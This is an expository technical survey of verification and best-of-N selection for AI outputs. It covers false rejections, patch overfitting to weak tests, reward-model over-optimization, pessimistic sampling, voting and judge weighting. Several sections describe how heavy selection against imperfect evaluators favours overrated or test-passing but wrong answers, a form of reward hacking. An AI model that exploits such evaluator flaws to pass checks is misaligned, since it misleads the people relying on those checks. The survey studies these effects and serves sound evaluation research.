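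Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, measured how rare correct patches are for SPR and its successor Prophet. They studied 69 of the defects, leaving out 36 that were deliberate changes to the software. For 45 of the 69, none of the 16 sets of possible patches searched contained a correct one, and most of the other defects had only one correct patch. Wrong patches that passed the tests were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones. For the programming language PHP, they were only tens of times as common. Long and Rinard attribute this to PHP's test suite, which has about ten times as many tests as that of any other program in the study.

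When the systems could try more kinds of patch, the possible patches included correct ones for more defects, but the systems often repaired fewer defects. They had more patches to test in the same 12 hours and were more likely to find a passing but wrong patch before the correct one.

A better generator partly made up for these weak tests. Prophet learned from patches written by people and tried the candidates most similar to them first. Its standard set of patches contained a correct one for 19 defects, and for 15 of these the first patch to pass the tests was correct. With hundreds of wrong passing patches for each correct one, a random order would put a correct patch first among those that pass less than 1% of the time.

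### When the evaluator rejects correct answers

Drawing more samples makes up for false rejections only if the budget allows more than one attempt. In one of Iyengar's datasets, a software agent resolved 32.5% of issues with a single attempt. When a language model had to approve the patch first, the figure fell to 25.1%. With N = 1 the success formula reduces to τp, so the evaluator accepted about 77% of the correct patches (25.1/32.5). The best policy was to use no evaluator with one attempt, a lenient evaluator with two attempts, and a stricter one with four or more.

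False rejections are also more common on problems where correct answers are rare. Zhou and colleagues found that τ falls as problems get harder, whichever model checks the answers. Their evaluators tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, and on hard problems their own solutions were often wrong. On the hardest problems, 39.1% of false rejections involved such a mistake. The 3/p rule becomes 3/(τp), so the number of samples needed grows faster with difficulty than it would if only p fell.

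Rejections by a good evaluator can be mostly mistaken if the generator is strong enough. The share of rejected answers that are in fact correct is

(1 − τ)p / ((1 − τ)p + (1 − f)(1 − p))

With τ = 0.95 and f = 0, this share is 0.6% for a generator that succeeds 10% of the time and 71% for one that succeeds 98% of the time.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to 50 unpublished physics research calculations with solutions from the experts who had contributed the problems, and at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. The experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these, all the disputed answers proved to be right, and the model scored 49 out of 50 with web access. Checking disagreements cannot reveal a wrong answer that matches a wrong solution, but such a match is unlikely here because the problems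 require numerical answers that are hard to guess.

With a weak generator, the researchers would have had many more rejections to investigate and much less reason to suspect the key.

### Measuring an evaluator's errors

To estimate τ and f, a user needs a sample of candidates whose correctness is known from a more reliable source, such as more thorough tests or an expert's reading.

The 3/N limit for a run of failed samples also applies to f, so showing that f is below 0.0001 requires testing about 30,000 wrong candidates without a single false acceptance.

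Labelling only the accepted answers takes much less work and measures precision directly. If 59 accepted answers in a row are correct, precision is probably above 95%. Li and colleagues did this by reading 50 passing programs per benchmark. Their figure of 4% for the improved tests comes from two wrong programs out of 50, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. But the measured precision applies only to the generator and the kind of problem in the sample, because precision depends on p. Estimating τ also requires labels for rejected candidates, which nobody collected in the study of Erdős problems.

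Averages over many problems can mislead, because an evaluator may be stricter on some than on others. The language model that judged software patches in Iyengar's data was more lenient on easy issues. Allowing for this difference cut the average error in predicting the system's success from 5.4 points to 2.7. The sample must also resemble what the system will face in use. Iyengar's method could use 32 labelled samples per problem from half of a benchmark to choose generators and sample counts for the other half, and come within a point of the best possible choice. But small samples from older, weaker software agents gave forecasts that were far too low for newer, stronger ones.

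Errors in the labels matter most when f is small. Suppose half of all candidates are correct, and the evaluator accepts all of the correct ones and 0.1% of the wrong ones. If the labels mark 1% of the correct candidates as wrong, the measured f is 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Stroebl and colleagues guarded against this by dropping 28 MBPP+ problems. On these problems, every program that passed the original tests failed the additional ones, regardless of which model wrote it, mainly because the additional tests compared large numbers incorrectly.

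Choosing N from a measured curve requires even more data, because the N that looks best may just be lucky. The margin of error therefore has to hold for every N at once. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, calculated how many generated answers this takes for systems that return the highest-scoring answer. On 100 questions, a standard method needs 192,000 answers to measure accuracy within about three points, with 95% confidence, for every N up to 64. Sarkar and Baichoo achieved the same with 79,133 by returning to every question in each round, so that differences in difficulty between questions no longer added to the uncertainty.

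## Choosing the highest-scoring candidate

Best-of-N sampling returns the highest-scoring candidate and needs no pass mark. Unlike a system with a fixed pass mark, it can become less likely to return a correct answer as the number of samples grows.

### Accuracy at the top of the scores

The precision that limits a pass-or-fail system is an average over all the candidates it accepts, but the winner of best-of-N usually comes from about the top 1/N of scores. Scoring errors concentrate there because a candidate can get a top score either by being good or by being overrated.

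Take an imaginary evaluator that gives only three scores.

| Score | Share of candidates | Share of these that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 1% | 20% |

The lower two scores match the true share of correct answers, but the top 1% are mostly wrong answers that the evaluator overrates. The next table shows how often two selection rules return a correct answer.

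| Samples | First candidate scoring at least 0.9 | Highest-scoring candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 41.3% |
| 10 | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| 100 | 86.5% | 45.6% |
| 1,000 | 86.5% | 20.0% |

With 1,000 samples, at least one overrated candidate has almost certainly turned up, and best-of-N always prefers a candidate from that group.

Overall measures of accuracy can miss this problem. A common one is AUC, the probability that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. If the evaluator scored the overrated 1% at 0.3, its AUC would rise only from 0.68 to 0.69, but best-of-1,000 would be right 90% of the time instead of 20%. *Beyond the Score*, a study of virtual drug screening, likewise argues that AUC matters less when a laboratory can test only a few of the compounds it has ranked.

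More samples push the winner's score up. They are therefore harmless if the share of correct candidates never falls as the score rises, and they eventually hurt if that share drops at the very top. For scores without ties, Iyengar gives the exact chance that the winner is correct:

P = N × p × E[H(Y)^(N−1)]

Here Y is the score of a random correct candidate, and H(Y) is the chance that another candidate scores lower. Each of the N candidates is correct with probability p and is chosen if the other N − 1 all score lower. As N grows, P approaches the share of candidates at the top of the score range that are correct.

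That share can differ greatly between tasks, even for the same evaluator. Iyengar scored answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by combining many weaker evaluators. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, picking the highest-scoring answer gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected each answer. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same method reached about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge's verdict.

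A developer can check for this problem by labelling the candidates that score highest. For N = 1,000, the ones that matter are roughly the top 0.1%, and a random sample of a few hundred candidates would probably include none of them.

### The cost of a noisy score

Many tasks have better and worse answers instead of right and wrong ones. A simple model for these assumes that score and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Measure both in standard deviations from the generator's average. A candidate with score s then has an expected quality of ρs. If m_N is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws, the winner's expected score is m_N, and so

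expected gain in quality = ρ × m_N

The maximum grows slowly. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000.

If two generators' answers differ by two standard deviations in average quality, ρ × m_N must equal 2 for the worse generator's N samples to match one sample from the better generator.

| Correlation ρ | Required m_N | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | about 27 |
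| 0.8 | 2.5 | about 98 |
| 0.5 | 4 | about 18,500 |
| 0.4 | 5 | about 2 million |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | about 44 billion |

Selection can make up for a large quality gap between generators with relatively few samples if the evaluator is perfect, but the number needed soon becomes impossibly large if the evaluator is mediocre. This number depends only on the gap divided by the correlation ρ, so halving ρ has the same effect as doubling the gap. For large N, m_N is close to √(2 ln N), so the number of samples grows roughly as e^(gap²/(2ρ²)). With an exact checker, by contrast, a generator that succeeds a tenth as often needs only ten times as many samples.

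Drug discovery involves the same trade-off between the number of candidates and the quality of the test. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) uses decision theory to help explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, despite huge advances in technology. In the normal model, a fall in ρ from 0.5 to 0.4 is enough to cancel a 100-fold increase in the number of compounds screened.

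The winner's score also overstates its quality. With ρ = 0.5 and 1,000 samples, the winner scores 3.24 standard deviations above average, but its expected quality is 1.62 above. Still, more samples never lower expected quality in this model, because a higher score always means higher expected quality. The table's last rows depend on that relation holding for scores five or more standard deviations above average, where a developer would have almost no data to check it.

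### How far best-of-N moves from the generator

Best-of-N changes the distribution of answers that users see, and the size of the change has a simple upper limit. Let u be the share of the generator's answers that a candidate outscores. For one random candidate, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N, it has density N·u^(N−1). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

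KL = ∫ N·u^(N−1) · log(N·u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, this is 1.4 for 10 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

The formula is exact if no two candidates ever tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that in general it is an upper bound. For example, if a generator produces only two answers, equally often, selection can shift its output distribution by at most log 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as the number of candidates increases.

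Best-of-N cannot return any answer more than N times as often as the generator produces it, because the density N·u^(N−1) is never greater than N. Some safety proposals limit the amount of selection for this reason. The bound also limits how much damage an evaluator's errors can do when N is small.

### Measuring over-optimization

Over-optimization occurs when selecting for a higher score lowers true quality. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of how over-optimization grows in language models.

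Measuring true quality with human judges would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons of pairs of answers. They then ran best-of-N, using a small model to select the answer and the large model to score it. As N grew, the selected answer's score from the large model rose at first and then fell, while its score from the small model kept rising.

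With d as the square root of the KL divergence, this curve fitted the grades:

gain in true quality = d(α − βd)

Gao and colleagues chose this form using data for up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed its prediction in an experiment with up to 60,000. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because d grows slowly with N, the gain declines gradually. If it peaks at 100 samples, about three-quarters of the peak gain remains at 10,000, and the gain reaches zero at about 5 million.

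Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more selection. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models were barely better than chance.

Generator quality made less difference to over-optimization. Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but true quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between the small reward model's score and the true grade was nearly the same. At least for these two sizes, using the cruder generator did not mean having to stop sampling sooner.

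Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for example, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and heavy selection will then pick answers that are far too long. Independent, normally distributed noise in the scores cannot explain the fall, because the normal model would then apply and expected quality would keep rising.

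Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models to measure how the best achievable gain depends on training data. They took preferences from a 70-billion-parameter model and used reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. As the number of training comparisons M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain grew roughly as √(log M), so each tenfold increase in data added less than the one before. For the smallest reward model, a curve in log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse.

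Their theory explains why samples and data limit each other. If true quality is normal with standard deviation σ, the gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2qM)})

where K is the KL divergence and q is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits what any amount of selection can achieve. At N = 1,000 it allows 3.44 standard deviations, and a perfect evaluator gets 3.24. The second term arises because, in this model, comparisons provide information only about the answers compared. The theory recommends a K close to log(qM), which means that the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the training data. Past that point, a developer needs more comparisons before more samples can help.

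### A limit on every selection method

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much a better selection method than best-of-N could reduce over-optimization. They considered every method that can sample from the generator and use both the evaluator's scores and the generator's probability of producing each answer.

Their results depend on two quantities. One is ε², the mean squared difference between the evaluator's score and the true reward, averaged over the generator's answers. The other is the coverage coefficient

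C = E[π*(y) / π(y)], with y drawn from π*

where π is the generator's distribution of answers and π* is a better distribution that the method tries to match. Despite its name, C is not the same as coverage. It measures how much more often π* produces its typical answers than the generator does. If π* is the generator restricted to its correct answers, every correct answer becomes 1/p times as likely, so C = 1/p.

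Huang and colleagues prove that for any method, and any C of at least 16 that the generator allows, there is a problem on which its average reward falls short of π*'s by at least

¼ · √(C·ε²)

The shortfall is at least a quarter of the square root of the product of the coverage coefficient and the mean squared error, no matter how many candidates are sampled. For example, if a correct answer is worth 1, the success rate is 1% and the mean squared error (ε²) is 0.01, the shortfall on the worst such problem is at least 0.25. If the success rate is ten times lower, the evaluator's mean squared error must also be ten times lower to keep the same limit.

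The odds rule for pass-or-fail evaluators has the same form. If such an evaluator accepts every correct answer, ε² is close to its false acceptance rate f when p is small, so C·ε² is close to f/p, the ratio of wrong to correct answers among those it accepts.

### Why best-of-N has a turning point

For best-of-N itself, with rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that once N is large enough the shortfall is at most a constant times

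C·log(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²)

The first term reflects the risk that the generator has not yet produced a good answer, and it falls as N grows. The second reflects the evaluator's errors. Best-of-N returns any given answer at most N times as often as the generator does, so the mean squared error among winners is at most N·ε². The typical error is then at most √(N·ε²), a bound that grows with N.

Huang and colleagues also construct problems on which the shortfall grows at this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. This shows that performance can get worse, which the growing upper limit alone does not prove. The best N balances the two terms, but the worst-case shortfall is still proportional to (C·ε²)^(1/3), while the limit for all methods is proportional to (C·ε²)^(1/2). If C·ε² is 0.001, those powers are 0.10 and 0.03.

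Best-of-N does better when answers are either right or wrong. No correct answer's probability then has to rise by more than a factor of 1/p, and the first term shrinks exponentially, as e^(−Np). About (1/p)·log(1/ε) samples bring best-of-N close to the best possible guarantee. For ε = 0.05 this is about 3/p, the same number that gives 95% coverage. Drawing many more samples barely improves the chance of finding a correct answer and increases the chance of finding an overrated one.

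### Pessimistic rejection sampling

Best-of-N uses one number, N, to decide both how long to search and how strongly to trust the scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method they call inference-time pessimism, which has an additional setting β:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over these candidates is exactly 1. This expression is a candidate's weight.
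3. Go through a fresh set of N candidates and accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the weight of a perfect score. Return the first one accepted, or one more random sample if none is.

In the three-score example, β = 0.1 gives a cutoff of about 0.4. Candidates scoring 0.3 get no weight, those scoring 0.9 get 4.95, and those scoring 1.0 get 5.95. The system then returns a candidate from the 0.9 group 94% of the time and an overrated one 6% of the time, so 86% of its answers are right. Best-of-N always picks an overrated candidate when the sample contains one, however small its lead in score, whereas this weighting gives a slightly higher score only slightly more weight.

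Accuracy stays at 86% whether N is 1,000 or a million, because the weights depend on the scores and not on N. Extra samples only make the cutoff more accurate and make it more certain that a candidate will be accepted. With a suitable β, the method comes within a constant factor of the limit for all methods. Choosing β is difficult because in theory it should be about √(ε²/C), and a developer usually knows neither ε nor C. With β = 0.001, the example system would return only overrated candidates and be right 20% of the time, like best-of-N.

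Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics and science questions, using 8,192 samples and the best β for each combination of task and models. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on grade-school arithmetic by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, probably because best-of-N is already close to optimal for tasks with right and wrong answers. In these tests, the pessimistic method helped mainly when the evaluator was poor.

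### Competition between the tails

The bounds describe worst cases and do not predict whether accuracy on a particular problem will rise or fall. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, predict this from the scores of correct and wrong candidates. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct candidate outscores every wrong one, so at large N only the upper tails of the two score distributions matter.

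Suppose the scores of correct and wrong candidates are normally distributed, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest of n scores from either group is about μ + σ√(2 log n), where μ and σ are that group's mean and standard deviation. At small n, the mean matters most. As n grows, the second term becomes larger, and the group with the larger standard deviation eventually has the highest score, even if its mean is lower.

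| | Correct candidates' scores vary more | Wrong candidates' scores vary more |
|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates score higher on average | Accuracy rises towards 100% | Accuracy rises, then falls towards zero |
| Wrong candidates score higher on average | Accuracy falls, then rises towards 100% | Accuracy falls towards zero |

If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher mean wins. In the top right case, the wrong candidates catch up at about

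n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

This number is very sensitive to the spreads. With means 2 apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, it is about 3,000, but raising the second standard deviation to 2 lowers it to about 7. The formula also leaves out the success rate, p. A sample of n contains about np correct candidates and n(1 − p) wrong ones, so the wrong candidates catch up sooner when the generator is cruder. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect between their two generators, but they measured degrees of quality rather than right and wrong answers.

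Even when accuracy rises towards 100%, it rises more slowly than coverage. The chance that a wrong candidate scores highest falls as a power of n rather than exponentially. Apart from slower-changing factors, the exponent is (σ_c/σ_w)² − 1. If the standard deviation is 20% larger for correct candidates than for wrong ones, the exponent is 0.44, and cutting failures to a tenth would take almost 200 times as many samples by the power law alone.

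Yano and colleagues tested the theory on Brown and colleagues' samples, which include 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. They scored the answers with six reward models. In about 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher mean score but wrong answers had a larger spread of scores. Under the theory, accuracy should then rise and later fall as more answers are sampled. Yet average accuracy mostly kept rising. With one 8-billion-parameter reward model, it rose from 33.5% at 32 samples to 39.5% at 8,192. On the problems where over-optimization occurred, it fell from 15.7% to 4.9%.

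One likely reason for the difference is that many turning points lie beyond 8,192 samples. Another is that real scores are often not normal. For several of the reward models, a normal curve failed a goodness-of-fit test on more than half of the problems checked, and small departures from normality matter most in the tails. The measurements at 8,192 samples are also less informative than they look. Each problem had a pool of only 10,000 answers, so the result depends mostly on whether a few top-scoring answers happen to be correct.

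The theory also gives a stopping rule that needs no labels. After at least 32 samples, the system fits two normal curves to the scores and assumes the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers. If the other curve is wider and the number of samples has passed the estimated n*, the system stops and returns the best candidate so far. With the same 8-billion-parameter reward model and a budget of 8,192 samples, the rule used 28% fewer samples and left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 39.4%. On the problems with over-optimization, it raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, still well below the 15.7% achieved with best-of-32.

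## Combining many weak judgements

Best-of-N is only as good as the evaluator that scores the candidates. When no single evaluator is good enough, a developer can combine many judgements. This tends to cancel their random errors, but not the errors they share.

### Majority voting finds the most common answer

The easiest judgements to obtain come from the candidates themselves. In majority voting, each candidate counts as one vote for its own final answer. The generator produces each possible answer with a fixed probability, and each answer's share of the votes approaches that probability as N grows. Bay and Yearick conclude that the vote settles on the generator's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. If that answer is wrong, extra samples make the result worse.

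Suppose a generator gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%.

| Samples | Chance that the vote is right | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 35% | 78% |
| 101 | 2% | nearly 100% |

The right answer wins a vote if it gets more votes than any other answer, even if it gets less than half. If a generator is right 20% of the time and its mistakes are scattered over many different answers, the right answer still wins. As votes are added, accuracy on a benchmark therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the generator's most common answer is correct, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling.

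Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, generated 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. Voting levelled off at 45% accuracy after about 64 samples, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, reached 88%. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so the other 25 points of voting's accuracy came from problems where the correct answer won without a majority because the wrong answers were scattered.

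Voting is of little use when the generator is very crude. If each candidate is correct with probability p = 0.001, the right answer can win only if every wrong answer is even rarer, so the mistakes must be spread over at least a thousand different answers. A good evaluator could pick out the one correct candidate in a thousand, but a vote would almost always discard it.

### Amplifying a small edge

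A language model can also compare two candidates and pick the better one. Sunkaraneni and colleagues show how repetition could make an unreliable comparator reliable. Suppose that, given any correct candidate and any wrong one, it picks the correct one with probability at least ½ + σ. If the votes are independent, the majority of r votes (with r odd) picks the wrong candidate with probability at most

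e^(−2rσ²)

A comparator that is right 60% of the time has a margin over chance of σ = 0.1, and taking the majority of about 150 votes brings the error below 5%. Halving σ quadruples the number of votes needed for the same guarantee.

To choose among N candidates, the system compares every pair and returns the candidate with the most wins. If every correct candidate beats every wrong one, the winner must be correct, because a wrong candidate can beat only other wrong ones. Mistakes in comparing two wrong candidates don't matter. There are fewer than N² pairs, so the chance of failure is at most

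(1 − p)^N + N² × e^(−2rσ²)

The first term is the chance that no candidate is correct, and the second is an upper bound on the chance of choosing a wrong one when a correct one exists.

The number of votes per pair needs to grow only with the logarithm of N, but the number of pairs grows with the square of N. By the 3/p rule, a generator with p = 0.3 needs about 10 samples, which make 45 pairs. One with p = 0.001 needs about 3,000 samples, which make about 4.5 million pairs, each needing several votes. Comparing every pair is therefore practical only for a fairly good generator, unless a check that takes less compute first removes most candidates.

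### Choosing among eight patches

Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, using GPT-5.4 nano to write eight patches for each issue and to compare them. The system first collected five separate verdicts on each patch and dropped any patch that got no approvals. It then compared the remaining patches in pairs, showing each pair in both orders. A patch won only if the model picked it both times, so a bias toward the first patch shown could not decide the result.

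The system solved 76.4% of issues without access to the hidden tests. A single attempt solved 67.0%, and perfect selection would have solved 79.0%, so the system achieved 78% of the possible improvement. Simple rules did much worse on the same patches. Picking the shortest patch solved 69.4%, and picking the one most similar to the others solved 70.0%.

Stricter filtering did not help. The system solved 75.8% without the first round of verdicts. It solved 76.0% when all five verdicts had to be favourable, because the filter had begun to remove correct patches. A knockout tournament solved 74.6%. It needs far fewer comparisons, but a single loss eliminates a correct patch.

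More votes per pair soon stopped helping too, as these results for comparison without the filter show.

| Votes per pair | Issues solved | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|
| None (random patch) | 68.4% | $0.90 |
| 1 | 75.5% | $0.97 |
| 3 | 76.2% | $1.10 |
| 15 | 75.9% | $1.85 |

If the comparator had a positive edge on every pair, enough votes would have raised the result to 79.0%, but it stopped about three points short. Repeated calls on the same pair are fresh samples, so they should be independent given that pair. More likely, the comparator picks the wrong patch more often than not on some pairs, and adding votes there makes the wrong choice more likely to win. A comparator that is always right on 60% of pairs and always wrong on the rest has an average edge of 0.1, but repeating its calls cannot improve its accuracy.

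### Where comparison recovered little

The average edge varied widely between tasks. In the table, "gain recovered" is the system's improvement as a share of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved.

| Task | Average edge σ | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, two hardest levels | 0.40 | 85% |
| GSM-Plus, grade-school arithmetic | 0.38 | 77% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 0.18 | 46% |
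| SWE-bench Verified, comparator with repository access | 0.09 | 40% |
| SWE-bench Verified, comparator without it | 0.04 | 24% |

On the first two tasks, a comparator with 1.7 billion parameters was enough. On the MATH problems, it raised accuracy from 48.8% for a single answer to 71.2%, while majority voting reached 58.6%. The last two rows use the same Qwen3.6-27B patches, so they differ only in the information the comparator had.

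Comparing answers also worked better than scoring each one separately. On GSM-Plus with eight candidates, comparison picked a correct answer 75.5% of the time, and separate scoring did so 62.8% of the time. The separate scores were too coarse, and two or more candidates tied for first place in 93% of cases.

The comparator sometimes failed to help or made results worse. On patches from Gemma-4-31B, comparison solved 61.0% of issues, slightly fewer than the 62.8% solved by always taking the shortest patch. Taking the shortest patch was also unreliable, since on another model's patches it solved 29.4% while a random pick solved 53.8%. On CommonGen, which tests whether a text includes a required set of concepts, comparison lowered success from 80.5% to 73.0%.

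On Blocksworld, a planning puzzle, the full system raised success from 59.5% to 99.0%. A simple program that checks plans did equally well on the same candidates and used about a sixth as many tokens, so there is no reason to replace an exact checker with a committee of models.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Different models used as judges can still make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. On average, a judge accepted about half of them. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by at least six judges, but a third were.

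A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of what such a panel is worth. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine judge models in which ρ was about 0.39, which makes the nine worth about two. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never make the panel worth more than 1/ρ, or 2.6.

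Extra votes can even make accepted answers less reliable. Let τ_k and f_k be the shares of correct and wrong candidates that the majority of k votes accepts. By the odds rule, precision depends on the evaluator only through the ratio τ_k/f_k. Going from one vote to k therefore lowers precision exactly when

f_k / f_1 > τ_k / τ_1

Majority voting lowers precision when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers get a favourable verdict 75% of the time, and the other 40% get one only 5% of the time. A single vote accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a large majority vote accepts about 60%, because it accepts nearly all of the first group and almost none of the second. If 90% of correct answers always pass and the rest never do, extra votes don't change how many correct answers are accepted. When 40% of candidates are correct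 (p = 0.4), precision then falls from 56% to 50%.

Precision can rise even when the false acceptance rate also rises. If each vote instead accepts any given correct answer 60% of the time, the majority of a large number of votes accepts all the correct answers, and precision rises from 46% to 53%.

Iyengar found that real judges helped on one benchmark but not on another. The table compares a single vote with the majority of nine, where each vote comes from a randomly chosen judge.

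| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wrong answers accepted | up 5% | down 25% |
| Change in correct answers accepted | up 3% | up 7% |
| Average precision, one vote | 72% | 57% |
| Average precision, nine votes | 72% | 64% |

On MATH-500, nine votes lowered precision on 61% of problems and barely changed overall success. On GPQA, nine votes raised precision on 86% of problems and raised overall success with 64 candidates by 4.8 points. Extra votes may not help on a new task, but a developer can check with a small set of labelled answers.

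Language-model judges may also favour their own work. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) lists this self-preference among their known biases. If all the candidates come from the judge's own model and get the same bonus, the ranking stays the same, but the bonus raises the false acceptance rate when the pass mark is fixed. If the candidates come from several models, or from models and people, the bonus also distorts the choice between them. Showing each pair in both orders does not remove this bias.

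### Weighting judges by their accuracy

One remedy is to give better judges more weight, rather than counting all judges equally as a simple average does. Saad-Falcon and colleagues did this in Weaver, a system that combines 33 reward models and language-model judges. Its weights follow from the odds rule. If a judge accepts correct answers with probability τ and incorrect ones with probability f, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by τ/f, and its rejection multiplies them by (1 − τ)/(1 − f). If the judges' errors are independent, these factors can be multiplied across judges. An acceptance from a judge with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.3 triples the odds, while one from a judge with τ = 0.6 and f = 0.5 raises them by only a fifth.

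Weaver estimates these rates with very few labels, by looking at how often the judges agree. For two judges i and j with independent errors,

P(i accepts) = τ_i·p + f_i·(1 − p)

P(both accept) = τ_i·τ_j·p + f_i·f_j·(1 − p)

The system can compute the left-hand sides by counting verdicts, and it estimates p from labels on about 1% of the questions. Three judges give six equations for six unknown rates, and 33 judges give 561 equations for 66 unknown rates. Weaver discards the judges that seem least reliable, turns the other judges' scores into yes-or-no votes, and finds the rates that best fit the equations.

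Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, with 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B.

| Selection method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Simple average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority voting | 72.2% |
| Single top-ranked reward model | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

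The simple average did worse than the single top-ranked reward model, so adding judges without weighting them can make results worse. Weaver also helped a weaker generator, Llama 3.1 8B. With judges no larger than 8 billion parameters, it reached 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for majority voting among the same model's answers, and came close to the 72% for majority voting with the 70B model.

Weaver's equations assume that judges err independently, but the judges' errors on MATH-500 were correlated. When two judges accept the same wrong answers, their agreement can lead the equations to overestimate their accuracy and give both too much weight. The combined odds are then too high as well. Three acceptances that each triple the odds multiply them by 27 if the judges are independent, but only by 3 if the second and third judges always copy the first. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each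 added judge helped less than the one before, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions. Weaver also had trouble on AIMO 2024, a set of competition problems, because so few of the candidates were correct.

The results on GPQA are hard to reconcile. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the questions. Iyengar's figure of about 43%, mentioned earlier, came from picking the answer with the highest Weaver score on each of 646 GPQA questions. The generators were different versions of Llama 70B, but that seems unlikely to explain a 29-point gap. One possible factor is that Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried fitting separate weights for easy and hard questions, grouped by the share of correct answers, which a user without an answer key would not know.

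Running 33 judges on every candidate takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained a model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation used for checking by 99.97%. A model trained this way also learns whatever mistakes the judges share.

### Examining each candidate for longer

Another remedy is to make each judgement more careful. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had a model sample many answers and check each one repeatedly. With this method, Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed o1-Preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on popular benchmarks.

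One prompt for checking solutions in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* tells the model to quote a solution sentence by sentence and write down its thoughts after each quotation. It also suggests working through difficult algebra in small steps and comparing sentences that serve the same purpose in different solutions. Zhao and colleagues found that such comparisons help locate errors, because a disagreement between two solutions suggests where to look. They also found that long chains of thought help a model solve a problem but are harder to check.

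In one study, checking became more accurate as the pool of candidates grew, an effect called implicit scaling. This is the opposite of over-optimization, but the two effects can occur together. Which is stronger probably depends on how good the checks are.

Without such help, Zhao and colleagues found leading models very weak at verification. Saad-Falcon and colleagues got a similar result with a self-verification method they tested as a baseline for Weaver. It averaged 66.9%, below the 68.4% for taking the first answer. Careful instructions and a capable model therefore seem to matter more than the number of checks.

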